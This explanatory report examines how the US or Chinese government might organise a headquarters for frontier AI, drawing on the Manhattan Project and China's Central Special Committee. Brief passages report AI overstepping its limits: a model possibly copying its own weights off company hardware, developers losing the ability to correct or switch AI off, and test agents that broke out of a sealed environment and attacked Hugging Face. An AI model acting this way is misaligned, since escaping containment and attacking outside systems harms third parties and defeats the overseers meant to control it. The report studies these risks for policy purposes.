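# How the US or Chinese national security state might organise a headquarters for advanced AI

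## What a government headquarters for advanced AI would have to do

An AI headquarters is a government body that directs a country's most advanced AI development or sets the conditions under which it proceeds. Neither the United States nor China has a complete one. Private companies build the strongest systems in both countries, and several agencies each have part of what a headquarters would need. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the upcoming talks between the two governments on AI safety, finds that neither has an arrangement that combines the skill to test models, authority over national security and access to the top political leaders.

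If a national security establishment became heavily involved in building high-level machine intelligence, the government would have to decide which body would be in charge and how to set it up. The national security establishment here means the military, the intelligence services and the civilian bodies that direct them or build their weapons. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though definitions vary slightly between surveys and papers. Many policy papers instead discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human. These differences matter less for the design of a headquarters than they might seem, because a government would have to set it up before anyone knew which of the three it would get.

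Part of this question is old by the field's standards. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) asked when the state would and should step in, what legal and other tools it could use to control AI companies, and how likely governments were to treat AI research as a matter of national security before it produced transformative abilities. He did not ask which office would control the companies. In 2018 researchers still published most basic AI work openly, and Dafoe treated secrecy as something that might come. Companies have since introduced it themselves. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recall that OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, whereas companies now keep private much of the best information on how far AI automates AI research.

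### The jobs, from chips to release

Whoever took charge would start with chips, electricity and data centres. These supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, needs an enormous amount of it. A government can build compute, lease it, or jump ahead of other customers in the queue. On jumping the queue, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president prioritise defence orders and direct industrial supplies. The government might use the act to absorb so much compute that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model, which would effectively ban private frontier development without a law prohibiting it. She adds that this is open to dispute in practice, especially without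 approval from Congress or the courts.

A headquarters would also need people who know how to train frontier models. Most of them work for companies, and many have ties abroad that investigators would examine before granting them a security clearance for secret work. The headquarters could hire them, borrow them, or leave them on a company's payroll under contract. That choice would largely determine whom they obey when the company and the government disagree.

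Training turns compute, data and code into model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that, before any release, a thief could steal the weights of a model in use inside the lab, the developers could misuse the model, or a capable enough model could copy its own weights off the company's hardware. Someone with authority therefore has to watch the training run as well as the product.

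Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so protecting them is a separate task. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would require AI data centres that receive federal help to meet existing security standards. It warns that those standards leave gaps against the most sophisticated attackers. It also wants the government to directly help builders and operators with security design, personnel screening, monitoring, supply chains and penetration testing, in which authorised specialists try to break in.

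The headquarters would also have to test each model for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. At present, companies largely decide for themselves what level of ability should trigger stronger controls. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets such levels for cyber operations, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. A government body could adopt the companies' levels or set its own. Either way, it would need testers who could tell whether a model had reached one.

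A headquarters would then have to decide who may use the resulting model. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the AI company Anthropic made that decision for Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public and gave it to a select group of technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Armed forces and spy agencies would be among those asking a headquarters for access.

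### Who does this work now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI build frontier models in the United States. All four remain in private hands, and private money covers most of the cost. The labs have commercial ties through cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals, business sales and consumer platforms. The Cairo Review gives these ties as one reason Washington will avoid a direct takeover for as long as it can, since a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution that the government could not settle quickly. The labs, in turn, need the government's help with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets.

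It is unusual for a strategic technology to begin with so little state involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was involved much earlier. A 2023 US executive order did require companies that trained large models to share safety test results with the federal government, and she describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

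China would also start from private firms, though the state is more involved around them. Luong (2024), in *Ngor Luong Testimony*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the Chinese government funds most of the country's basic AI research. Private or partly private firms, however, do most of the training of frontier models. One is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab whose parent company is the investment firm High-Flyer. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot China's AI Ambitions* lists signs of official favour towards the two firms. The state named a High-Flyer affiliate a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023, and DeepSeek's Beijing arm was among thirty main drafters of a plan for data security standards. This shows that officials knew and valued the firms, but it is thin evidence of control because it doesn't show who would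 decide whether DeepSeek may release a model.

Beijing could presumably take over a lab faster than Washington, but it has less reason to because it can already steer labs through party channels, data rules, model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy, and a clumsy seizure could destroy the incentives that made the labs successful.

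### Four degrees of state control

"Nationalisation" is a poor word for the range of possibilities, since it names only the far end. Four degrees are worth separating.

- Coordinating: the body brings agencies and companies together and sets priorities, and relies on their cooperation. Chinese state bodies do this when they draw private firms into consortia and national projects that leave the firms formally autonomous.
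- Examining: the body sees and tests models, and the company still decides what happens next. A US executive order of June 2026 opened a voluntary 30-day channel through which labs can give the government access to a model before release.
- Directing by contract or order: the state tells a company what to build, supply or withhold, and the company keeps its property. In mid-2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model.
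- Owning: the state itself holds the company, the data centres or the weights. The nearest current American example in the wider industry is only partial, the stake that the Trump administration took in the chipmaker Intel.

Much of the argument about AI and the state concerns soft nationalisation, in which the state gains more control of private AI companies without owning them. An essay in the Cairo Review predicts that Washington will do this in steps, first requiring reporting and testing, then setting conditions on training and release, and then moving to classified development and priority claims on hardware. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. This is one writer's forecast, though the legal obstacles to a takeover support it. The steps may also happen out of order. When the government moved against Fable 5, it said it knew of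 a way round the model's safeguards but gave no evidence or details in public, so a state can evidently give orders about a model before it has a settled procedure for examining one.

### A headquarters in name

To work in practice, a headquarters for advanced AI would have to settle six questions: who commands it, who owns the computers and the model weights, who employs the researchers, who can stop the work, who oversees it from outside, and what law and funding it rests on.

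A president or a party leadership can found an office in an afternoon and announce that it leads the national AI effort, but the announcement doesn't give it any of the powers behind those questions. The computers and weights stay with the companies until the state buys or takes them, and the researchers remain company employees. In the United States, the office has no budget of its own unless Congress provides one, and it cannot halt a training run without a statute, a contract clause or an emergency power that holds up in court. Legislative oversight also achieves little if the office makes no decisions to review. The office can hold meetings and write strategies, but it will learn of a dangerous model only when the company chooses to report it. Anyone assessing the Super Intelligence Force, for which President Trump named a head in October 2026, has to ask the same six questions.

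Organisations without formal authority can also influence government decisions about AI. Amazon Web Services, a cloud company with no public mandate, may have started the Fable 5 dispute. Press reports suggest that it alerted US officials to a possible way of misusing the model. Intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department and White House officials then seem to have improvised a decision between them. The Cairo Review concludes that nobody can yet say who has the authority to delay or restrict a frontier model.

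### Why a state would step in, and why it might hold back

Theft of model weights is the most practical reason for the state to get involved. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined foreign state without government assistance. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* identifies models still in testing, and those that companies use for their own AI research, as especially valuable targets for China. The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to help with security but a much weaker reason for it to command the research, and IFP proposes only conditions and assistance.

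Military use is a stronger reason for government control. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which had put its Claude models into classified systems but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If armed forces come to depend on a model for cyber operations or targeting, they will want assured access and the right to override its maker's rules. How much control the government then takes probably depends on how many suppliers it has. A defence ministry would find one company's veto annoying if three others had equally good models, but would see it as a private company conducting foreign policy if no other company had the model it needed.

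The most serious reason is loss of control, the possibility that developers build an AI they can no longer correct or switch off. A company that stops work on safety grounds may lose its customers to a rival that carries on, whereas a government could in principle order everyone to stop. But that assumes the government is cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralisation is wise, warns that a careless or insecure state project could damage national security more than the present arrangement. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, ask how much risk the Pentagon's civilian officials would tolerate if the department played a large role in AI development. Their impression from the history of nuclear weapons is that uniformed officers would run large risks for a small increase in the chance of winning a war, but they say it is unclear whether civilians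 would do the same. An impression is weak evidence, but the question matters because a halt depends on leaders being willing to order one.

Rivalry between the US and China drives the political push for a headquarters, because each government's precautions give the other a reason to take more. The commission that heard from Luong also formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024, after the wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, treats that recommendation as the high point of growing calls for government involvement, and cautions that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values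 override the state's claims, while American analysts often regard Chinese labs as nationalised in all but name.

However, state control would probably slow the work. The Cairo Review warns that a Chinese lab that answers mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute, and this concern applies at least as well to the United States. Delays could also lose American companies business, since foreign customers who cannot count on American models may turn to Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download. But some people want slower development. Fist and colleagues wrote their recommendations after AI company employees signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development, and those employees would presumably welcome some delay.

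Talent is harder to requisition than hardware because researchers can resign, and some would do so rather than work on weapons or submit to clearance rules. Beijing appears to take this risk seriously. Its policy documents emphasise pay reform, attracting talent and movement between firms and research institutes, which suggests that it does not think it can staff a frontier lab by decree.

The last objection is that a headquarters could concentrate power. Rulers have needed soldiers and officers to carry out repression, and those people have sometimes refused. Dafoe points out that autonomous weapons could remove a dictator's need for their consent, and that lie detection and pervasive surveillance could shift power further from the public to its leaders. A headquarters that held the strongest models and also decided who may use them would give those means to very few people, and to even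 fewer if the government merged the labs into a single project. Private ownership is only a partial defence, because badly made regulation can concentrate power in a few companies instead, as Fist and colleagues warn. The timing of outside oversight matters because a legislature that waited until the models were finished would have to impose its rules on the people who controlled them.

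## The Manhattan Project, with one general over many contractors

Until Congress passed its first law on the atomic bomb, almost a year after Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project answered to the president, a few officials and one Army engineer, General Leslie Groves. Companies and universities did nearly all the work. The project's organisation matters more to the design of an AI headquarters than its speed, because the Army knew almost nothing about nuclear physics in 1942 and still managed to direct the people who did. Supporters of a government AI project usually cite the speed.

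### From a scientists' committee to an Army command

President Franklin Roosevelt set up a small uranium committee in October 1939 after Albert Einstein warned him by letter that Germany might be working towards a bomb. In June 1940 he placed the work under the National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. The American Institute of Physics records that the uranium committee's military members then left because the new body was explicitly civilian.

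Late in 1941 Roosevelt reserved the main policy decisions for a Top Policy Group. The Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) lists the group's members as Bush, his deputy James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's first public history of the project, available on Atomic Archive, reports that only three of them, Wallace, Stimson and Bush, attended the meeting of 16 December 1941.

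The Army joined the project when the scientists needed factories. By May 1942 the scientists had four possible ways of making material for a bomb, could not tell which was best, and recommended preparing all four for full production. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling 2010), Bush turned to the Army Corps of Engineers because secrecy favoured one of the armed services and the Corps knew how to build. The Corps took over engineering design, procurement and the choice of sites, with about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget, while the scientists kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million.

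This division worked badly. Colonel James Marshall, who set up the Manhattan Engineer District under an Army general order of August 1942, delayed buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. Nobody had the authority to settle such disputes. In September the Army put Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command of the whole project. Within two days he moved to acquire the site and obtained a higher priority for materials.

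Bush and Stimson also created a Military Policy Committee to supervise Groves. Stimson proposed seven or nine members, but the committee ended up with three. Groves had wanted three because he could keep that many people well informed, according to the encyclopaedia article *Military Policy Committee*. Bush was the chair, with Conant as his alternate. Admiral William Purnell represented the Navy, and General Wilhelm Styer represented the Army.

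The committee was small enough to deal with single appointments. Minutes held by the National Security Archive, a private collection of declassified documents, show the members agreeing that Commander William Parsons, a naval officer, was the best engineer for the bomb laboratory. Purnell offered to raise it with the head of the Navy. So the committee supervised Groves but also made requests for him when his own rank was too low. His authority kept growing. Under a July 1945 memorandum (National Security Archive, 1945), he had overall direction of the bomb project, and his deputy and Purnell were to coordinate with commanders in the Pacific before the first attack.

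### Who owned the plants and who employed the staff

The Army paid for the sites and plants and hired contractors to design, build and run them. Under this arrangement, now called government-owned, contractor-operated, the state owns a laboratory or factory, and a company or university runs it and employs its staff.

| Site | Main work | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction | Tennessee Eastman (electromagnetic plant); Union Carbide (gaseous diffusion plant) |
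| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | DuPont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and making the bombs | University of California |

Groves had to persuade DuPont to take on plutonium production. He appealed to its managers' patriotism and told them that the president gave the project high priority. They replied that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work, and that they thought mass production of plutonium by 1945 unlikely, but they took the job. The scientists in Chicago who had developed the reactor were disappointed that a private firm would build and run the production plant.

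Scientists had more success in resisting the Army. Groves planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with its researchers in uniform. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists whom the director, Robert Oppenheimer, badly wanted, objected that a chain of command should not settle scientific questions. Groves and Conant then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Oppenheimer would direct the science, and the Army would maintain and guard the post. Bacher joined on the understanding that he would resign as soon as the Army militarised the laboratory, which it never did. Even in wartime, a few people with rare skills could bargain over whom they would work for before they signed on.

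Local residents had much less bargaining power. Pry (2010) writes in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* that the government expelled more than 1,000 people from Oak Ridge with three weeks' notice, paid them $34 an acre, and gave no explanation to them or to the state's governor.

### How one decision reached the president

The choice of production methods in late 1942 went through every level of this structure in about six weeks. Three of the four candidate methods separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, magnets or diffusion of uranium gas through a porous barrier. The fourth used a reactor to turn uranium into plutonium.

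On 12 November the Military Policy Committee took the advice of Groves and Conant and cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing. It sent the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. Two days later the S-1 Executive Committee, a group of the project's leading scientists, ratified the decision. OSTI traces this committee to Conant's habit of consulting the programme chiefs and a few planners instead of the larger group that was supposed to advise him.

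Then the scientists discovered that Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work, was building the first experimental reactor under a stadium grandstand in Chicago without having told them or Groves. Groves and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that a runaway reaction in the middle of a city was very unlikely. The chain of command had missed an experiment that might have endangered the public, because Compton had not thought to ask.

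Groves wanted one more check, so he appointed a review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer. Its other members came from DuPont, which stood to get the reactor contract. The committee favoured gaseous diffusion and wanted only a small electromagnetic plant. On 1 December, before the argument was settled, Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction. The Chicago reactor achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day. Conant disputed the committee's view of the electromagnetic method and reached a compromise with its members on 10 December. Groves had already drafted the report to the president. Bush submitted the amended version on 16 December, and Roosevelt approved it on 28 December.

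Gosling calls Roosevelt's approval inevitable, given the earlier commitments. Roosevelt could still have refused, but by the time he saw the options, Groves had narrowed them and drafted the text presenting them, and a contractor had started work. The head of an AI headquarters could gain the same influence over a president who has no time to study the alternatives.

The project could resolve a later crisis without going to the president, because the goal and the budget stayed the same. In the summer of 1944, samples from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge showed that reactor-made plutonium fissioned spontaneously too often for a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. Oppenheimer dropped the plutonium gun in July, and by August he had rebuilt the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Groves and Conant supported the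 change.

Groves could also stop work immediately. When magnet coils at the electromagnetic plant shorted out in December 1943, he visited and shut down the first production unit. Only the president and his closest advisers could have stopped the whole project, and they had no reason to consider it while they believed that Germany might be ahead. German scientists were in fact little closer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the start. An intelligence mission dispelled Allied fears of a German bomb in 1944, but the American work continued.

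### Cost, workforce and first call on materials

The project far outgrew its early budgets. OSTI puts total appropriations under Bush's civilian research office at $14.6 million. Roosevelt approved $500 million in December 1942, and by the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion. American national output was a little over $200 billion in 1944, so the project cost roughly one percent of one year's output, spread over several years.

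Historians commonly put the peak workforce at about 125,000, in mid-1944. Pry writes of hundreds of thousands of workers, which is plausible only as a count of everyone who passed through. Many did pass through Hanford, where the population reached 50,000 by the summer of 1944. Labourers who found a vast camp of tents and barracks with little to do often left soon after they arrived.

In a war economy, the project needed priority as well as money to get steel and copper. A law of June 1940 let the president put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones, much as the Defense Production Act does now. Officials gave each project a rating, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. In its internal history of the system, the Manhattan District (1947) explains that the project's overall rating stayed level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The rating was AA-3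 in July 1942 and AA-2X in March 1943, and reached AA-1, the top ordinary grade, only in July 1944.

The district's main advantage was its exemptions. From September 1942 it could give individual orders the emergency AAA rating if it could justify doing so. From June 1943 it could buy machine tools without the prior investigation that the War Production Board, the agency in charge of wartime industry, required of others. By May 1944 the War Department and the manpower authorities were writing that the project took priority over every other activity in the country. Copper was still too scarce, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge.

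### What Congress paid for without knowing

In the first years Groves didn't need Congress to vote on the bomb, because he drew on money it had already given the War Department for engineering and for speeding up production. By 1944 this money was no longer enough, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush briefed the three leaders of the House, who agreed to the spending without reservation. The speaker, Sam Rayburn, would learn in advance where the requests were in the appropriations bill. He and the two party leaders would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question the requests.

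Pry counts seven members of Congress who knew about the project, three in the House and four in the Senate. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with a *New York Times* reporter, puts the number at eight. It also describes an innocuous clause that provided $800 million in 1944, or about $12 billion in today's money. With the same adjustment for inflation, the project's full cost would be about $33 billion.

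Senator Harry Truman nearly exposed the secret when his committee on defence spending began an inquiry that led towards the project, but Stimson persuaded him to drop it. As vice president in 1945 Truman still did not know what the money was for, and Stimson briefed him only after Roosevelt's death made him president. Wallace, his predecessor as vice president, had sat in the Top Policy Group. The office therefore did not guarantee access, which depended on whom Roosevelt chose to include.

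Pry argues that historians underrate Congress, since the project could not have gone ahead without these few leaders. He is right that it needed them for the money, but in his account they never question a plan, ask for a test result or set a condition, so it is hard to call their role oversight. The arrangement also depended on unusual trust in Stimson and on wartime unity, and Pry himself questions whether today's partisan Congress could repeat it.

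### Compartments, and the spy inside one

Groves divided the project into compartments. Each group worked on a narrow technical problem and kept its results from the others, which limited what one leak could reveal. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. An Army account of the district's security, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an agreement with the FBI and naval intelligence under which the Army's intelligence division watched over civilians under military control and much of the munitions industry.

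Secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, which Gosling considers an overwhelming advantage. But secrecy also kept useful knowledge from people who needed it. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had been developing thermal diffusion, another way of enriching uranium. Roosevelt had ordered the Navy kept out of the project's deliberations, even though an admiral sat on its supervising committee, and Groves did not catch up with Abelson's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in April 1944. By then both of the big uranium plants were in trouble. Groves soon gave a contractor ninety days to get a thermal diffusion plant running at Oak Ridge, with 2,142 columns compared with the 100 in Abelson's plant. The project had probably lost a year or more in which it could have been building the plant. Secrecy was only part of the cause, because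 Bush and Conant had seen reports on the method in 1942 and judged it too slow.

Oppenheimer won an exception to compartmentalisation at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk freely behind a guarded fence because their work on theory, metallurgy and explosives was interdependent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with a group of British scientists, took advantage of this openness. By Gosling's account, he passed nuclear information to the Soviet Union from 1942 until 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. Compartments offered little protection against a spy who worked in the most open part of the project.

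The system did keep the project secret from Germany and Japan. However, a leak like Klaus Fuchs's would do more damage with AI. Fuchs could save Soviet scientists time, but they still had to build reactors and separation plants. If a spy copied the weights of a frontier model, his government would need only enough compute to run it.

### Scientists who objected

The strongest organised dissent came from the Chicago laboratory, after Germany's defeat had removed the original reason for the bomb. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the weapon before international observers instead of using it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Four senior scientists who advised Stimson, including Oppenheimer and Compton, considered a demonstration that same month and told him they saw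 no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's warning, then wrote a petition to Truman. Seventy scientists signed the 17 July version, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms. Szilard sent it through official channels. Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

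An opinion piece in Common Dreams concludes that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. That is fair to the petition but too simple for the Franck Report, whose main proposal other scientists did consider. The dissenters could reach the president, Congress or the public only through the people they disagreed with. Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* compares their concerns with those of AI researchers today. AI company employees can still publish an open letter, but they probably could not if they worked on a classified project.

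### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People have loosely compared AI with the Manhattan Project for years. Martin and Halina note in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that speakers applied the label to both the company DeepMind and military programmes, which have little in common as organisations.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She first compares a US president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer to investors.

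Gibbons's second objection, in the same War on the Rocks essay, concerns "surety", the Pentagon's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. States guard their warheads closely, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as they can. She adds that AI agents may also escape on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. She recalls that Einstein came to see signing the 1939 letter as his biggest regret, and she wants policy to give the government time to deal with such threats.

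But Gibbons's contrasts describe who controls AI today, which a government headquarters would be set up to change. An official who took over release decisions would answer to an elected president. A state project without customers could keep its strongest model in a guarded building and give only a few users access. Gibbons partly concedes the point when she writes that models as dangerous as some experts claim should receive the same surety as nuclear weapons. The National Interest (2025) also separates the Manhattan Project's lessons from the popular picture of a mad dash, and argues that Americans misread the project and that China, rather than the US, is applying those lessons.

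The reply is more convincing about custody than about command. Groves's project belonged to the government, but for three years it escaped most of the democratic checks that Gibbons contrasts with company rule. State custody also would not have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, unless the government's engineers had built a better enclosure than OpenAI's.

A more serious difference is that in 1942 no company sold atomic bombs or had customers who depended on them. DuPont could take on plutonium as an extra job and keep its chemical business. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the development of AI and of the bomb polar opposites because the US government started and oversaw all of the nuclear work. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) warns that historical analogies comfort people because they already know how the old story ended. In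 a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Tooze points out that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, while those behind the bomb were scientists, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted to repeat Groves's arrangement would have to contract with firms that already own the product, or take it from them.

The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) described the goal as a weapon equal to between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT, and the desert test that July showed that it worked. Frontier AI has no comparable end point, because developers keep building better general-purpose systems, each with uses they did not plan. Emergency powers that people will tolerate for three years are harder to defend for AI, since nobody can say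 what would end them.

The Manhattan Project is still a good guide to the means a state can use: contracts, priority ratings, a small supervising committee and a commander with the president's backing. It is a much weaker guide to taking over an existing industry or deciding when to stop.

### The handover to civilians

Bush and Conant had begun pressing Stimson in the autumn of 1944 to prepare for peacetime, when Congress would expect its normal powers back. Pry describes how quickly Congress reclaimed them after Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 was the programme's first dedicated law, and it transferred the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Manhattan District transferred its activities on 31 December 1946, and the commission took charge the next day, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan District Formed*. The Army gave up its command, but the commission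 kept the contract system, and the University of California went on running Los Alamos.

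## China's bomb programme under the Central Special Committee

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the Soviet Union stopped helping with the design. For the last two of those years, the Central Special Committee, made up of fifteen senior officials under Premier Zhou Enlai, directed the work. Groves had built the American bomb by hiring companies, whereas the committee could order factories, railways and laboratories to help because the Chinese state already owned them. But the rest of the government needed the same engineers and materials.

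### Before the committee

Party leaders launched the weapons programme on 15 January 1955. About two years later Moscow promised a prototype bomb and technical data. Moscow withdrew the promise by letter in June 1959, while construction at many of the main Chinese sites was at its peak (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Zhou then passed on the leadership's decision to start from scratch and allow eight years for a bomb, according to *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025), an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal.

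The job fell to the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry. The government had set up the National Defence Science and Technology Commission in 1958 to oversee the ministry, with Marshal Nie Rongzhen as director, according to Wikipedia's *Second Ministry of Machine Building*. That year the ministry's Ninth Bureau founded the Beijing Institute of Nuclear Weapons to receive the Soviet material. The institute's staff built a store for the model bomb and drawings in under three months, but the Soviet Union never sent either, according to an official Chinese history of the nuclear industry translated by the US government's JPRS in *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988).

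The institute now had to design a bomb itself. Party leaders transferred three well-known scientists, Wang Ganchang, Peng Huanwu and Guo Yonghuai, to be deputy directors, although none had worked on a bomb before. Physicists at Los Alamos had bargained over whom they would work for, but the official Chinese history mentions no such bargaining in Beijing and praises the scientists for hurrying to their posts.

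The institute was short of almost everything. It borrowed a firing range from army engineers. Its theorists worked in shifts around the clock, calculating the physics of an implosion on hand-operated and electric desk calculators. Later the Academy of Sciences gave them priority on its 104 computer, then the fastest in China.

These were also the years of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. Other ministries had their own emergencies, and the Second Ministry could not order them to give up staff or facilities, so the Chinese Communist Party's leaders did so in the name of its Central Committee. On 16 July, the CCP Central Committee (1961) ordered the Health Ministry to give up about twenty medical researchers and thirty senior doctors, and the trade union federation to hand over a large sanatorium. It also classed all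 the Second Ministry's freight as military transport.

Nie tried to improve coordination from below. In 1961 he said that the Second Ministry, the missile academy and the Academy of Sciences had to work as one, and his commission set up joint groups to link the Academy of Sciences with the other two. But the programme also needed railways, power stations, metals and chemicals, which other ministries controlled. According to Chen, the new committee was set up because no existing body had both the rank to lead the work and the power to move resources.

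### Fifteen officials and what they controlled

In September 1962 the leaders of the Second Ministry proposed testing a bomb within two years. Mao approved the plan and told everyone to cooperate. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, created the Central Special Committee that November.

Chen lists all fifteen members of the committee, which Zhou chaired. The seven vice-premiers were Nie, He Long, Li Fuchun, Li Xiannian, Bo Yibo, Lu Dingyi and Luo Ruiqing. The seven members of ministerial rank were Liu Jie, who headed the Second Ministry, Zhao Erlu, Zhang Aiping, Wang Heshou, Sun Zhiyuan, Duan Junyi and Gao Yang. Li Fuchun ran the State Planning Commission and Li Xiannian the Finance Ministry, so the committee included the officials who allocated materials and money as well as Liu Jie, whose ministry needed them.

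| Body | Part in the bomb work |
|---|---|
| Politburo and Mao | Created the committee; Mao made the final decision on the test |
| Central Special Committee | Settled priorities and moved people, materials and money between ministries |
| National Defence Science and Technology Commission, under Nie | Oversaw the Second Ministry and linked it with the Academy of Sciences |
| National Defence Industry Office, under Luo | Brought in researchers from outside the ministry |
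| Second Ministry, under Liu Jie | Ran the nuclear plants and the weapons institute |
| Beijing Institute of Nuclear Weapons | Designed the bomb |

The committee had to lead production, construction, weapons research and testing, and it checked whether organisations were carrying out the plan. Chen concedes that it was rather insubstantial compared with the research institutes. The scientists worked for the ministry and the Academy, and the ministry ran the plants. The committee's strength came from its members, who included the premier, so a minister who refused its requests would have been refusing the premier.

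Nie's commission remained, but he now took his disputes to a committee on which he was one of seven vice-premiers. At its second meeting, on 29 November 1962, the committee settled the largest dispute by ruling that the atomic bomb took priority over other advanced weapons. Until then, the missile and aircraft programmes had also had strong claims on the same specialists.

### How seven departments built one base

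The weapons institute needed a place to assemble its designs and test them with large explosions. The government had chosen a site in 1958, on a plateau more than 3,000 metres high in the western province of Qinghai. Builders had to bring even sand and stone from over 500 kilometres away. During the famine, the base assigned 1,500 officials and workers to farm, herd, hunt and fish so that the rest could eat.

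By the end of 1962 the site had a small hydropower plant, a repair shop, a blasting range and part of an explosives works. Construction of the neutron physics and radiation chemistry buildings had not begun because the Soviet Union had stopped sending designs. The institute could not keep to a two-year schedule with its experiments split between borrowed facilities in Beijing and a half-built base.

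Its leaders made their request on 10 October 1962, after a week of internal discussion, in a report to Nie, Luo and the Second Ministry. The report divided the work into five stages, with 15 months for the technical design and 21 for everything up to the test. The leaders said they could meet these dates only if they got the buildings, staff and equipment they needed.

The request reached the new committee within weeks. After the committee made its decision at its second meeting, Zheng Hantao, deputy director of its office, called in the departments that could carry it out. They included the ministries for building, roads and shipping, water and electric power, posts and telecommunications, and railways, together with the army's engineer and railway corps. Each agreed to do the construction work that matched its ordinary work. The Second Ministry, the construction ministry and the province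 then set up a single headquarters for the site under Li Jue, a leader of the weapons programme. The plan for 1963 added 100,000 square metres of buildings.

The committee also approved the transfer of 126 senior and mid-level engineers and technicians, along with several named specialists. Experimental staff began moving to Qinghai early in 1963, and Chen writes that the base was largely complete that year. In November the scientists successfully detonated a reduced-size version of the bomb without nuclear material, and in June 1964 a full-size one. Workers finished assembling the test bomb on 19 August 1964, about 22 months after the request.

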